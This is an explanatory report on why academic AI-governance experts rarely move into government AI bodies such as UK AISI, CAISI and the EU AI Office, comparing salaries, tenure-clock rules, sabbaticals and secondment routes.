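# Barriers to Moving Academic AI-Governance Experts into Government

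## The institutes, the academics and the routes between them

AI governance is the study and practice of the laws, standards, institutions and professional norms that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies that need experts in this field, many of whom work in universities. A few take government jobs, while others join on loan or advise from their own offices. Many qualified academics do none of these, for reasons that include pay, the academic calendar, vetting rules and doubt about whether the government post will last.

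The main employers are the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, and the EU AI Office. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed bodies similar to the British and American ones, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

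### The three bodies in late 2026

UK AISI is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test leading models before and after release, brief British and allied policymakers, and research remedies, such as ways to keep control of a system that does not behave as its makers intended. It has over 100 technical staff, along with policy, operations and strategy teams. Its funding is £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In mid-2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI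 officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ.

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, does similar testing on far less money. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025 with much the same duties, as FedScoop reported in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. By autumn 2026 its official name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

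Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, was about the fifth person to join, in April 2024. Reich (2025) describes three parts of the work in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*. Staff tried to make testing AI models a science with repeatable results, to replace the improvised exercises that each company ran for itself. They then built tests and ran them on unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the companies. They also spread the methods at home and abroad, which in practice meant launching an international network of institutes with ten government members in November 2024.

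CAISI's budget was $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in the previous two years. That is about one-eighth of the British figure, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). At roughly $250,000 per person for salary and overheads, it would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Raman is a former academic who was dean of engineering at Purdue University.

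The EU AI Office is a different kind of workplace because it is a regulator. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, its officials have been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

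The whole Office has over 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, which is responsible for the most capable models. Pisonero Hernández reported those figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing a Commission vice-president's reply to a member of the European Parliament. Press counts of the safety unit are slightly lower, at 36 in Stan and 37 in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The Swedish site Dagens PS, in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, puts the likely need at more than 150. Lucilla Sioli, an economist who has worked at the Commission since 1997, runs the Office. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience.

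These units are small enough that a single academic can make a visible difference, and they can use people from many disciplines. Machine-learning researchers and engineers form the core of UK AISI. Technical people are also the majority in the EU safety unit, and many of them have a background in cybersecurity. The European Commission, in *European AI Office*, also lists lawyers, policy specialists and economists, whose skills suit an office that has to interpret a statute and defend its decisions. Political scientists are useful wherever the work involves other governments. UK AISI studies how AI systems influence people's opinions, which is closer to psychology than to computing.

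Some recruits have come straight from research. Jan Brauner, the first member of the EU safety unit, came from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Some of his colleagues came from Google and UK AISI, and UK AISI recruits from intelligence agencies and technology companies as well as academia.

### Whether governments need such people on staff

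Reich uses the example of digital watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-made content, to argue for expertise close to government. A legislature can easily pass a law that requires watermarks, but it cannot write the technical standard, and the law can't be enforced without a workable one. The example shows only that lawmakers need contact with experts, not that they need to employ them.

Another of Reich's examples better supports employing experts rather than consulting them from outside. American officials designing the international network of institutes had to choose between an alliance of democracies, which would exclude China, and a scientific body open to any government. The choice depended on both foreign policy and what the tests could reveal. It came up during official business, so an outside adviser would probably have heard of it late.

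Confidentiality and speed are also reasons to employ staff. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had held back because of its hacking ability. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. A university team under a research contract would have struggled to get access or produce findings that quickly. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Without its own testers, a government has to take a company's results largely on trust.

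An opposing view is that a government can buy or borrow whatever expertise it lacks. The institutes already do so on a large scale. UK AISI has put over £15 million into grants for outside research, and the AI Office consults a scientific panel of independent experts and gets support from the EU's cybersecurity agency. Even people who want a stronger American centre do not necessarily want it to have a permanent staff of scientists. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", as FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Delescluse's appointment is also consistent with this view, since the Commission chose an experienced administrator with no direct background in AI safety to head its safety unit.

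Buying expertise works well when officials can write the question down in advance and wait for the answer. It works badly with secret material or a deadline of days, and the buyer still needs someone who can tell a sound evaluation from a poor one. So the counter-view is mostly about how many experts a government should employ and how many it should only consult. Nobody quoted here has measured whether decisions improve when academics are involved, and Sunak and Reich are both defending an institution they helped to build. The case for some in-house expertise is still strong, but the case that it must come from universities is weaker and depends on the task. Governments can find security engineers elsewhere, but scholars of AI law and international institutions work mostly in universities and think tanks.

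### The academic ladder

An American academic career starts with a doctorate, which takes about five or six years on a modest stipend. In computer science, a postdoctoral contract of one to three years often follows, usually paid from a senior colleague's grant. Law schools and political science departments rely less on postdoctoral posts. The next job is assistant professor, which starts the tenure clock, a fixed period, often about six years, after which the university either gives the person a permanent post or ends the appointment. A committee of colleagues decides, mainly on publications and letters from outside experts. Those who get tenure normally become associate professors, then full professors some years later. A university can dismiss a tenured professor only for serious misconduct or in rare circumstances such as a financial emergency.

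Britain has no up-or-out vote of this kind. A new lecturer serves about three to five years of probation and then holds an open-ended contract. Promotion to senior lecturer, reader or professor is decided separately. The open-ended contract gives weaker protection than American tenure because British universities can make staff redundant more easily.

Continental European systems differ widely in how early they offer academics a permanent post, so the riskiest age for a career break also differs. In Germany, researchers commonly work through a series of fixed-term contracts before they win a professorship, which usually makes them civil servants for life. In France, a researcher can become a *maître de conférences*, a permanent civil servant, within a few years of the doctorate. A French lecturer of 33 may therefore have a secure post to return to when an American of the same age is halfway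 through the tenure clock.

How academics are paid also affects a move into government. A sabbatical is a periodic leave from teaching, wholly or partly paid by the university. A common American pattern is one semester on full pay, or a year on half pay, after six years of service. Hard money is salary that the university pays from its own budget, and someone on it who leaves for a year leaves a gap in the teaching. Soft money is salary that depends on outside grants, and it supports most postdocs and many staff of research centres. If someone on soft money leaves, the grant may lose the person who promised to do the work.

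Many American professors also have nine-month salaries, which cover only the academic year. They can earn up to three more months' pay over the summer from grants, teaching or consulting. A professor with a nine-month salary of $180,000 earns $20,000 a month, which is $240,000 over a full year. Comparing the $180,000 with a twelve-month government salary therefore understates what the professor gives up.

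### Routes into government

Academics can work for a government in six main ways:

- In a permanent job, the academic resigns from the university and becomes a career official, who in a US agency normally stays through changes of administration, as 80,000 Hours explains in *The US AI policy landscape*.
- In a fixed-term job, which includes political appointments and many fellowships, the academic works for the government until a set date or the end of an administration and has to resign from the university or arrange leave.
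- On a secondment, the university lends the academic to a government body for a limited time and takes the person back afterwards; the US version for federal agencies is the IPA assignment, named after the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970.
- In a part-time consultancy, the academic keeps the university post and sells the government some days of work.
- On an advisory committee, such as the AI Office's scientific panel, the academic gives opinions on questions from officials but takes no part in daily work.
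- Through commissioned research, the government pays a university team to study a problem, and nobody changes employer.

Some people combine these routes. Jade Leung stepped down as UK AISI's chief technology officer at the end of September 2026, became its part-time vice-chair and took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Reich combined a sabbatical with a loan from Stanford, working full-time for the US institute from April 2024 to 17 January 2025 at no cost to the government. He suspects that being free was one of his main qualifications.

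### Who can say no

A move can fail because of barriers of willingness, release or acceptance. The academic may not be willing to go because the job pays too little, interrupts a research programme or looks likely to disappear. The university may not release the academic because the department has nobody else to teach the course, a grant depends on that researcher, or the administration will not keep paying for work done elsewhere. The government may not accept the academic because it lacks money or a vacancy, or because the candidate has the wrong nationality or cannot get a security clearance in time.

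Reich got past all of them. He was keen to join, he says he was "given the permission" to do so, and a centre with hardly any budget could accept him because he cost it nothing. He considered staying but chose to leave, because he was unsure what would happen to the institute under the new administration and because every further month in Washington used up sabbatical time he wanted for his own projects.

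The three barriers call for different remedies. A higher government salary does not help a lecturer whose head of department refuses leave, and a generous university cannot help a candidate who fails vetting. A complaint about money can reflect any of the three barriers, because the academic may face a pay cut, the university may have to hire a replacement, or the agency may have no funds for the post. The barriers also vary by route. An academic who takes a permanent government job resigns and so needs no release from the university, but resigning requires more willingness than any other route. Committee work requires little from the academic, the university or the agency.

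One barrier can also make another worse. If an agency takes nine months to make an offer, a candidate who was willing in spring may have a new grant and a full teaching load by winter, and the agency will record that the candidate refused. First-hand accounts of working in government come from people whom a university released and an agency accepted, so they are good evidence of why people join and leave but poor evidence of how often a dean or a personnel office stopped someone else.

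## Pay in government, universities and AI companies

Government AI bodies pay far less than the leading AI companies, but often about as much as universities. The pay an academic gives up by joining government therefore depends on the job they would otherwise do. A machine-learning researcher may be turning down a company offer worth several times the government salary, while a law professor is more likely to be choosing between the government post and staying at the law school, which may pay about the same.

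### UK AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a base salary on the civil service scale plus a technical allowance for specialists, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 advertisement for research scientists and engineers. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
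| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance exists because the base scale is too low for this labour market. The civil service has a separate pay framework for digital, data and technology staff, but UK AISI places these jobs outside it because they need deep expertise in AI safety and how advanced models work. The allowance lets the institute pay these specialists more without changing the scale for everyone else. It makes up 39% of pay at the bottom of Level 3 and almost half at Level 7. Base salary is the same at Levels 6 and 7, so the whole rise between them comes from the allowance.

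The allowance is ordinary salary that staff can spend as they like, according to the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, though the name can mislead people from outside the civil service. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to base salary. At Level 7 the contribution is about £21,600 a year, while the same rate on the full salary would give £42,000. Academics on secondment may get different benefits.

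University lecturers in Britain usually earn less than the lowest of these packages, so a technical job at UK AISI would be a pay rise for most of them.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has to use the European Commission's general salary grades, and its technical experts are on the same range as its lawyers and policy officers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares that range with pay at UK AISI, at the non-profit METR, which tests advanced models, and at the European offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The figures are annual base pay, without shares. For the AI Office, UK AISI and the companies, the technical column covers senior roles.

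| Employer | Technical roles | Policy and legal roles |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000–$175,000 | $49,000–$74,000 (policy), $58,000–$101,000 (legal) |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 | no figure |
| AI companies in Europe | $241,000–$422,000 | $199,000–$290,000 |

The Brussels figures come from the Commission's official grades, and the London ones come from civil service pay bands and UK AISI's job pages. For the companies, Gardhouse and colleagues averaged pay that employees reported on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, using only reports from European offices, mainly in London, Dublin and Munich. The company figures are therefore rougher than the public-sector ones, and they probably understate what the same firms pay in California. Some company roles in Europe paid more than $724,000.

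The gap in take-home pay between Brussels and London is smaller than the gap in the table. Commission staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, and most who move to Brussels from another country get an expatriation allowance of 16% of basic pay. The allowance raises the top of the Brussels range to about $126,000, the bottom of the London range for senior technical staff.

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the AI Office cannot match the companies' pay, but they criticise it for paying less than comparable public bodies. The figures support this criticism only for technical staff. Legal officers earn about the same in Brussels and London, and policy officers may earn more in Brussels. Britain pays technical staff more because of its technical allowance, which a political scientist in a policy post would not receive.

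### CAISI and the federal pay ceiling

Most office-based employees of the US government are on the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each. The government adds a supplement for expensive areas, which in Washington is about a third of base pay. It caps the total at the salary of political appointees at Level IV of the Executive Schedule, which was $195,200 in 2025 and is $197,200 in 2026.

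In December 2025 CAISI advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 (NIST, *Apply on USAJobs*). By February 2026 the range was $121,785 to $197,200, according to *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026), a listing on the job site FreshGovJobs. The top of each range is the federal pay ceiling.

The job site misleadingly labels the post as grade 12, where base pay stops at $96,770. NIST has its own system of broad pay bands, which links pay to performance. Its official notice covers two bands. Even the lower one requires a year of experience at the grade 12 level, and the upper one requires a year at the grade 14 level.

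Because of the pay ceiling, a world-leading expert on testing AI models and a capable senior evaluator can end up on the same salary, and CAISI has little room to pay the expert more. Some academics on loan avoid this problem by keeping university salaries above the ceiling.

### AI companies

Pay in industry varies so much that no single figure describes it. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their earnings. In 2021, a researcher at the 99th percentile of industry pay earned $1.94 million, against $392,000 at the same percentile in universities. In 2001, the figures were $595,000 and $301,000. These amounts are in 2015 dollars, so they would be higher in today's dollars.

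Typical pay in industry is much lower. Over 2011–2021, male AI researchers in industry averaged $158,000 a year and female researchers $113,000, in 2015 dollars. *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* (Ngo, 2026) reports a survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers that puts the average starting salary for a US computer science PhD at $121,667, 4.2% less than in 2025, after a fall of 9.2% the year before. This salary is within $120 of the lowest in CAISI's 2026 range.

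The leading AI companies pay much more. A research scientist at Meta earned about $335,000 in salary, bonus and shares, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. An academic who could get that job forgoes a lot of pay by choosing the government, but one whose alternative is an ordinary software firm may forgo none.

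Shares make the pay gap larger and harder to measure. Companies usually hand them over in stages, often over four years, and someone who leaves early loses the rest. Their final value depends on how well the company does. The Census records include shares employees have received and options they have exercised, but leave out unexercised options and any later rise in the shares' value, so the true gap at the top is probably wider than Akcigit and colleagues could measure. Government jobs offer nothing comparable, and a recruit who already owns shares in an AI company may have a conflict of interest.

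### Universities

In American computer science departments that award doctorates, the median nine-month salary in 2025 was $131,032 for an assistant professor, $149,014 for an associate professor and $203,943 for a full professor. These figures come from *Faculty Salaries*, part of the Computing Research Association's annual survey. Full professors earned about $230,000 at private universities and about $201,000 at public ones. The median postdoc earned $66,504.

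Faculty in other disciplines generally earn less than computer scientists. The average for all US faculty on nine- and ten-month contracts was $105,657 in 2024–25, according to the National Education Association's *Faculty Pay After the Pandemic* (2026). Political scientists' pay is probably closer to that average than to computer scientists' pay. Law schools tend to pay more than political science departments, though pay varies widely between schools.

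Besides summer pay, some academics earn income from second jobs. Akcigit and colleagues found that these jobs have provided a growing share of AI academics' income since 2017. The records omit most consulting fees, so the real share is larger. A full-time government post normally ends this work, and salary comparisons don't include the lost income.

### Two years in government for three academics

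The example below estimates how much three Americans would each gain or lose over two years in a government post. The figures are before tax and exclude pay rises, pensions and moving costs.

The new machine-learning PhD joins CAISI at the bottom of its pay range, $121,785. The tenured computer scientist earns the median salary for a full professor and joins at the maximum, $197,200. The assistant professor of law has an assumed nine-month salary of $130,000 and takes a policy post at about $144,000, roughly the starting pay for grade 14 in Washington.

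| Academic | Compared with university pay | Compared with a leading AI company |
|---|---|---|
| New machine-learning PhD | gains $66,000–$111,000 | loses about $426,000 |
| Tenured computer scientist | loses $13,000–$149,000 | loses $88,000–$450,000, before shares |
| Assistant professor of law | between a loss of $2,000 and a gain of $28,000 | loses $110,000–$292,000, before shares |

A new PhD who chooses government over a postdoc gains $111,000 if $66,504 is the postdoc's pay for a full year, or $66,000 if that figure excludes summer and the postdoc earns at the same monthly rate then. The company alternative is the $335,000 package at Meta. Someone whose best offer was the average starting salary for computer science PhDs would break even by choosing government.

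How much a professor loses by moving to government depends mainly on summer pay. Without it, the government salary is only $6,743 a year below the university one. A professor who normally earns three extra months from grants makes about $272,000 a year and would lose nearly $75,000 a year in Washington. The loss also depends on rank, since a tenured associate professor with full summer pay earns about $199,000, almost exactly the federal ceiling. The company comparison uses the European salaries that Gardhouse and colleagues collected for senior technical staff, so an American company would probably offer more. The few professors who could earn at the 99th percentile of industry pay would lose more than $3 million over two years.

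The law professor gains $28,000 if the university pays nothing over the summer, but would lose $2,000 if it provided a summer research grant of $15,000 a year. The result also depends on the grade. On CAISI's lowest salary, the same professor would lose $16,000 even without a summer grant. A political scientist on the all-fields average of $105,657 would gain about $77,000 in the grade 14 post, or $6,000 if the academic job came with three months of summer pay.

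Lawyers who could get a policy job at an AI company also face a large pay gap (last column). Some AI-governance scholars could get such a job, but a tenure-track law professor who has not sought one has probably already decided against that career. The professor's university salary is then the better comparison, and it makes pay a weak reason to refuse a government job.

### Fewer researchers left in universities

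Company pay also affects governments indirectly. When a company hires a researcher away from a university, governments have one fewer academic to recruit or borrow.

In 2011 new PhDs in AI were equally likely to go into industry or academia, but by 2020 nearly 70% chose industry, according to Stanford HAI's 2024 brief. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) traced researchers' careers through the affiliations listed on their papers. They found a growing net flow into industry, especially from elite universities to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Specialists in deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, were more likely than others to leave, as were the most cited researchers. They warned that the drain could leave fewer people to do AI research in the public interest.

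Akcigit and colleagues have since measured the shift to industry using earnings records, which cover people even after they stop publishing. The share of AI researchers in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. About 4.4% of academic AI researchers under 40 left academia in 2010, compared with 6.6% in 2021. Around 70% of those who moved to industry were still there five years later.

Akcigit and colleagues estimated what leavers gain by comparing them with academics who moved between universities. Both groups were willing to change jobs, so the comparison is fairer than one with people who stayed put. Three years after the move, those who went into industry were earning 63% more than those who changed universities. For scientists in general, the premium was 23%.

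In the research behind the 68% figure, "industry" means every employer outside universities and colleges. That includes technology companies, but also hospitals, a common destination for leavers over 45. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) use the online career profiles of 150,000 computer scientists to give a narrower measure. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of PhD graduates working in academia three years after their degree fell from about 61% to 47%. The share at six large technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%.

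Miserocchi and colleagues also show that the competition starts early. They studied the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, and compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores, backgrounds and careers. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six firms by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. If a government body waits until researchers are established, companies will already have hired some of the most promising.

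Among 63 North American departments that reported every year, industry's share of new US computing PhDs fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. The dip is consistent with Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which found that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22% from 2022 to 2024 and that the entire increase went to academia. The 2025 rise suggests that the dip was temporary. However, the departmental survey covers all of computing, and AI specialists may have behaved differently.

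Across all the US departments that answered the 2025 survey, 61.7% of new PhDs with known jobs went into industry, 32.2% into academia and 2.9% (44 people) into government. The government figure includes all types of agency and all areas of computing.

The academic share can fall without the number of academics falling, because the field is growing. The 63 departments awarded 1,351 doctorates in computer science in 2025, about 50% more than in 2020. The loss of experienced people is more serious for a government that wants a senior scientist, since the most-cited researchers are among the most likely to leave. A government can still recruit those who leave, but it then has to compete with a company salary instead of a university one.

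All of this evidence is about computer scientists. AI companies also hire lawyers and policy experts, but none of these studies measures how many of those hires come from universities.

### How much of the problem is pay

Gardhouse and colleagues call pay a major barrier to recruitment at the EU AI Office. They also blame slow hiring, the Commission's internal procedures and its efforts to balance staff from different member states, without trying to separate these causes. CAISI's recruitment notice relies on a power to skip parts of the normal process where there is a "severe shortage of candidates", which confirms the shortage but doesn't explain it.

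Comparing the three bodies gives a rough test of whether pay affects hiring. UK AISI's top technical package is worth nearly $190,000 at about $1.30 to the pound, which is similar to CAISI's pay. Yet UK AISI has far more technical staff than CAISI could afford. The much larger British budget can explain that difference, but pay cannot. The AI Office pays its technical staff much less than UK AISI and has struggled to hire them, as one would expect if pay mattered. But it also hires more slowly and under stricter rules, so its difficulties can't be attributed to pay alone.

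People who have moved from companies to government tend to give reasons other than pay. Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined UK AISI in April 2024, almost certainly for less money. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argues that safety research is moving too slowly compared with AI, and that governments need technical people to help them coordinate a response. Very few senior researchers were doing that work, so he expected to have more influence there than in a company. He consulted many people, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. He also describes his relief at leaving company safety research, which had made him uneasy because it can speed up AI development as well as make it safer.

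Irving does not mention his salary. His account seems sincere, but he wrote it for his employer's website to attract applicants, and people who refused similar offers over money have no comparable place to explain why. He has since left the post of chief scientist. His case shows that a government can attract a senior researcher for a time without matching a company's pay, but not how many others it could attract.

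Academics may be easier to persuade to join government than company staff. Many who work on AI have stayed in universities through a decade when leaving would have sharply raised their pay. They presumably value something else more, such as freedom to choose their own questions, permission to publish or a secure post. A government that offers them a higher salary but not these things may still fail to recruit them.

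This supports the argument that government pay only has to be near market rates, because other attractions can make up the difference. UK AISI offers access to models before their release, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish and influence over policy. In the comparison by Gardhouse and colleagues, its senior technical staff earn 40% to 50% of what the AI companies pay in Europe, excluding shares, compared with about 25% at the EU AI Office and about 80% at METR. On this evidence, half of the company salary is enough to staff an institute of UK AISI's size, although a quarter may be too little. Three employers are too few to establish the threshold precisely, and it is probably higher for people with large debts or families to support.

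Pay is therefore likely to be the main barrier for machine-learning researchers who have an offer from a leading AI company, and for full professors with high summer or consulting income. It is much less likely to be decisive for postdocs, or for law and politics scholars who plan to stay in academia. The technical allowance mainly helps the machine-learning researchers. That is sensible if the institute is short of engineers, but it does little to bring in experts on regulation.

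Higher salaries also mean fewer staff when the budget is fixed. If CAISI doubled its spending per person to compete with AI companies, its budget would pay for about 20 people instead of 40.

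## Tenure, sabbaticals and the timing of a move

A law or politics scholar may earn as much in government as at a university but be unable to take the time away. American assistant professors have about six years to earn tenure, and a year in government either uses up one of those years or delays the tenure decision. Tenured professors don't face this risk, but most can leave easily only in certain years, and seldom for more than two in a row.

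### The years before tenure

On a six-year tenure clock, the university decides in the sixth year, but the candidate usually must submit the tenure file by the summer before so that senior scholars elsewhere can read it and write their letters. That leaves five years to produce the work. Many universities also hold a smaller review around the third year, and a bad result can end the appointment.

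Research universities expect different publications in different fields. A political scientist usually needs articles in refereed journals and often a book from a university press. A law professor needs long articles in law reviews, and a computer scientist needs papers at selective conferences and some grant funding. Teaching and committee work are also considered, but they rarely make up for a thin publication record.

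Publishing is slow, so a gap in writing shows up in a scholar's record only later. A politics article can easily take 18 months from first submission to acceptance, and longer if the first journal rejects it. Student editors choose most law review articles in two seasons, around February and August, and an author who misses one waits half a year. Computer science conferences decide within months. A political scientist who writes nothing in year three may therefore have few new articles in year five, just before outside scholars read the tenure file.

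Professors can pause a manuscript more easily than they can leave grants and students. US federal rules require the funder's approval when the lead researcher leaves a project for more than three months. Doctoral students need supervision, and a professor who recruits none for a year has fewer co-authors later. This matters most in computer science, where students do much of the work on a professor's papers.

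Government work often can't fill the gap in an academic's publication record, because outsiders never see it. Reich explains that the US institute's agreements with AI companies governed the sharing of information about its tests. Someone who spends eight months on such tests may therefore have nothing to show a tenure committee. Briefings and negotiations produce no publications. UK AISI, however, lets some technical staff publish.

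### One year away on a six-year clock

Suppose an assistant professor starts in August 2026, spends one academic year in government and publishes nothing from it. If the university stops the tenure clock for that year, the timing follows the example in the University of Arizona's *Promotion Clock*, where someone who takes a full year of unpaid leave in year three comes up for tenure in year seven.

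| Year in government | Clock | File due | University years before the file | Time from return to file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Runs | Summer 2031 | 5 | – |
| Year 3 (2028–29) | Runs | Summer 2031 | 4 | 2 years |
| Year 3 (2028–29) | Stops | Summer 2032 | 5 | 3 years |
| Year 4 (2029–30) | Runs | Summer 2031 | 4 | 1 year |
| Year 4 (2029–30) | Stops | Summer 2032 | 5 | 2 years |

If the tenure clock keeps running, the professor loses a fifth of the time available for research. The time left after returning, shown in the last column, matters just as much. If a new politics project takes a year to research and write and 18 months to get accepted, only a professor who left in year three and stopped the clock has the two and a half years needed to start one on returning. A computer scientist who needs a year for the work and six months for acceptance would have enough time in every case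 except leaving in year four with the clock running.

Leaving in year four has the advantage that a professor can already have several papers submitted, which journals will review during the absence. Leaving in year three may also clash with the smaller pre-tenure review.

Stopping the tenure clock also costs a professor money, because it delays promotion by a year. In American computer science departments, the median associate professor earns about $18,000 a year more than the median assistant professor.

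### What universities allow

Universities differ widely in whether they stop the tenure clock for government service. The rules below come from Carnegie Mellon University's *Public Service Leaves* (1991), the University of California's *Limitation on Total Period of Service with Certain Academic Titles*, Stanford Medicine's *Leaves* (which reproduces parts of the university-wide handbook), the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *General Leave Policies*, and a notice from the Harvard Chan School of Public Health.

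| University | Length of leave | Tenure clock |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | Two years; up to four for elected office or a major political appointment | Stops on request, automatically for up to two years in total |
| University of California | The chancellor approves each case | Runs, unless the work is "substantially unrelated" to the academic career |
| Stanford Medicine | Normally no more than two years in a row | Stops for unpaid leave, but a separate ten-year limit on the appointment does not move |
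| Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences and Harvard Chan School | One year, with a possible second | Runs at the Chan School if the leave is for professional reasons |

Carnegie Mellon's rules are the most helpful to an agency that needs to hire quickly. The university waives its usual application deadlines when public service requires it, and it cannot refuse to stop the tenure clock for the first two years of a leave the provost has approved. Its four-year leaves are for posts such as cabinet and sub-cabinet positions, so a researcher who tests models at CAISI would probably get two years.

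The University of California's rule on leave works badly for AI-governance scholars. Assistant professors there have eight years to earn tenure, longer than at most universities, but leave counts towards the eight unless the chancellor agrees that the work has little to do with the person's academic career. A scholar of AI regulation who joined CAISI would almost certainly not qualify for this exception, because the job is so close to the research. The other grounds for stopping the clock are personal, such as childcare, illness and bereavement, or events outside the person's control. Taking leave in the year of the tenure review does not postpone the review either.

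The University of California's *Leaves of Absence/Leave for Service to Governmental Agencies* covers only US federal agencies and public bodies in California, so a professor who wanted to join UK AISI would need another kind of leave. The university's general policy, *Leaves of Absence/Other Leaves Without Pay*, normally allows leave of more than a year only for people with tenure or its equivalent.

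At Stanford and Arizona, the rule applies to unpaid leave. A professor whose university keeps paying their salary during a loan to government may not count as being on unpaid leave, so the tenure clock may keep running. Before accepting such a loan, an assistant professor needs a written answer from the university on whether the clock will stop.

Other universities leave the decision to an administrator or set a deadline. At Duke, the provost may stop the tenure clock for one or two semesters if the professor asks, according to the university's *Faculty Appointment Relief Management*. The University of Illinois requires professors to make this request when they request leave. They cannot reverse the decision, and the university does not normally grant an extension afterwards. A professor who accepts a government post before reading the rules could be unable to stop the clock for that year.

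Tenured professors can lose their posts if they stay away too long. Harvard allows no more than two successive years of leave, after which the professor must return or resign. Under Harvard Medical School's *Leaves of Absence*, every appointment, tenured or not, ends automatically if the holder stays away longer. A professor who does so has to apply for a job again. The Harvard Crimson's *On Tenure, Larry Summers Would Likely Not Have Found Leeway to Return* reported that the Obama administration pointed to the two-year limit when Lawrence Summers left his post as the president's economic adviser.

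Stanford makes an exception for "high government service", according to Stanford Magazine's *Job Security* (2012), written while Condoleezza Rice was secretary of state. John Etchemendy, then provost, explained that a tenured professor on such leave can return without anyone's permission, but loses that right by taking a job in industry first. A post at an AI institute may be too junior to qualify. An IPA assignment can last four years, but a Harvard professor could serve only two of those years.

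Harvard has also limited professors' ability to do both jobs at once. Since 2017, professors in its Faculty of Arts and Sciences have had to go on unpaid leave if public service takes more than 20% of their professional effort, according to *New FAS Policy Restricts Professors' Ability to Hold Public Service Positions* (D'Arms, 2018). The head of the history department objected that this could deter professors from large public projects.

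### Whether policy work counts towards promotion

Most of the surveys on this point come from political science, especially international relations. Maliniak, Peterson and Tierney asked international relations scholars how they value different kinds of publication, and found that the kinds generally considered relevant to policy are undervalued in tenure decisions. Scholars agreed on this whether or not they had tenure and whether or not they considered their own research relevant to policy, so the finding does not look like a grievance of junior staff or of people who do policy work. However, it is based on scholars' answers, not on a count of who got tenure.

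*Policy School Deans Want It All* suggests that policy schools are no safer than political science departments for academics who want to work in government. It compares the answers of deans of international affairs schools with those of the heads of 50 leading political science departments. Both groups require refereed articles in prominent journals and books from leading university presses, but the deans also expect substantial work with policymakers and the public. At such a school, a year in government may help meet the demand for policy work while making it harder to meet the demand for research.

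Scholars can still deal with government in smaller ways. In the survey behind *Cult of the Relevant*, most international relations scholars reported some form of policy engagement, with only small differences by rank. Much of this engagement, such as media interviews, opinion articles and blog posts, took little time and carried the scholar's name. Tenured and untenured scholars at research-intensive universities differed in how often they engaged, but there was no appreciable gap elsewhere. A full-time government post takes far more time than an opinion article and often carries no byline, so the small overall differences by rank are weak evidence that junior scholars could take one.

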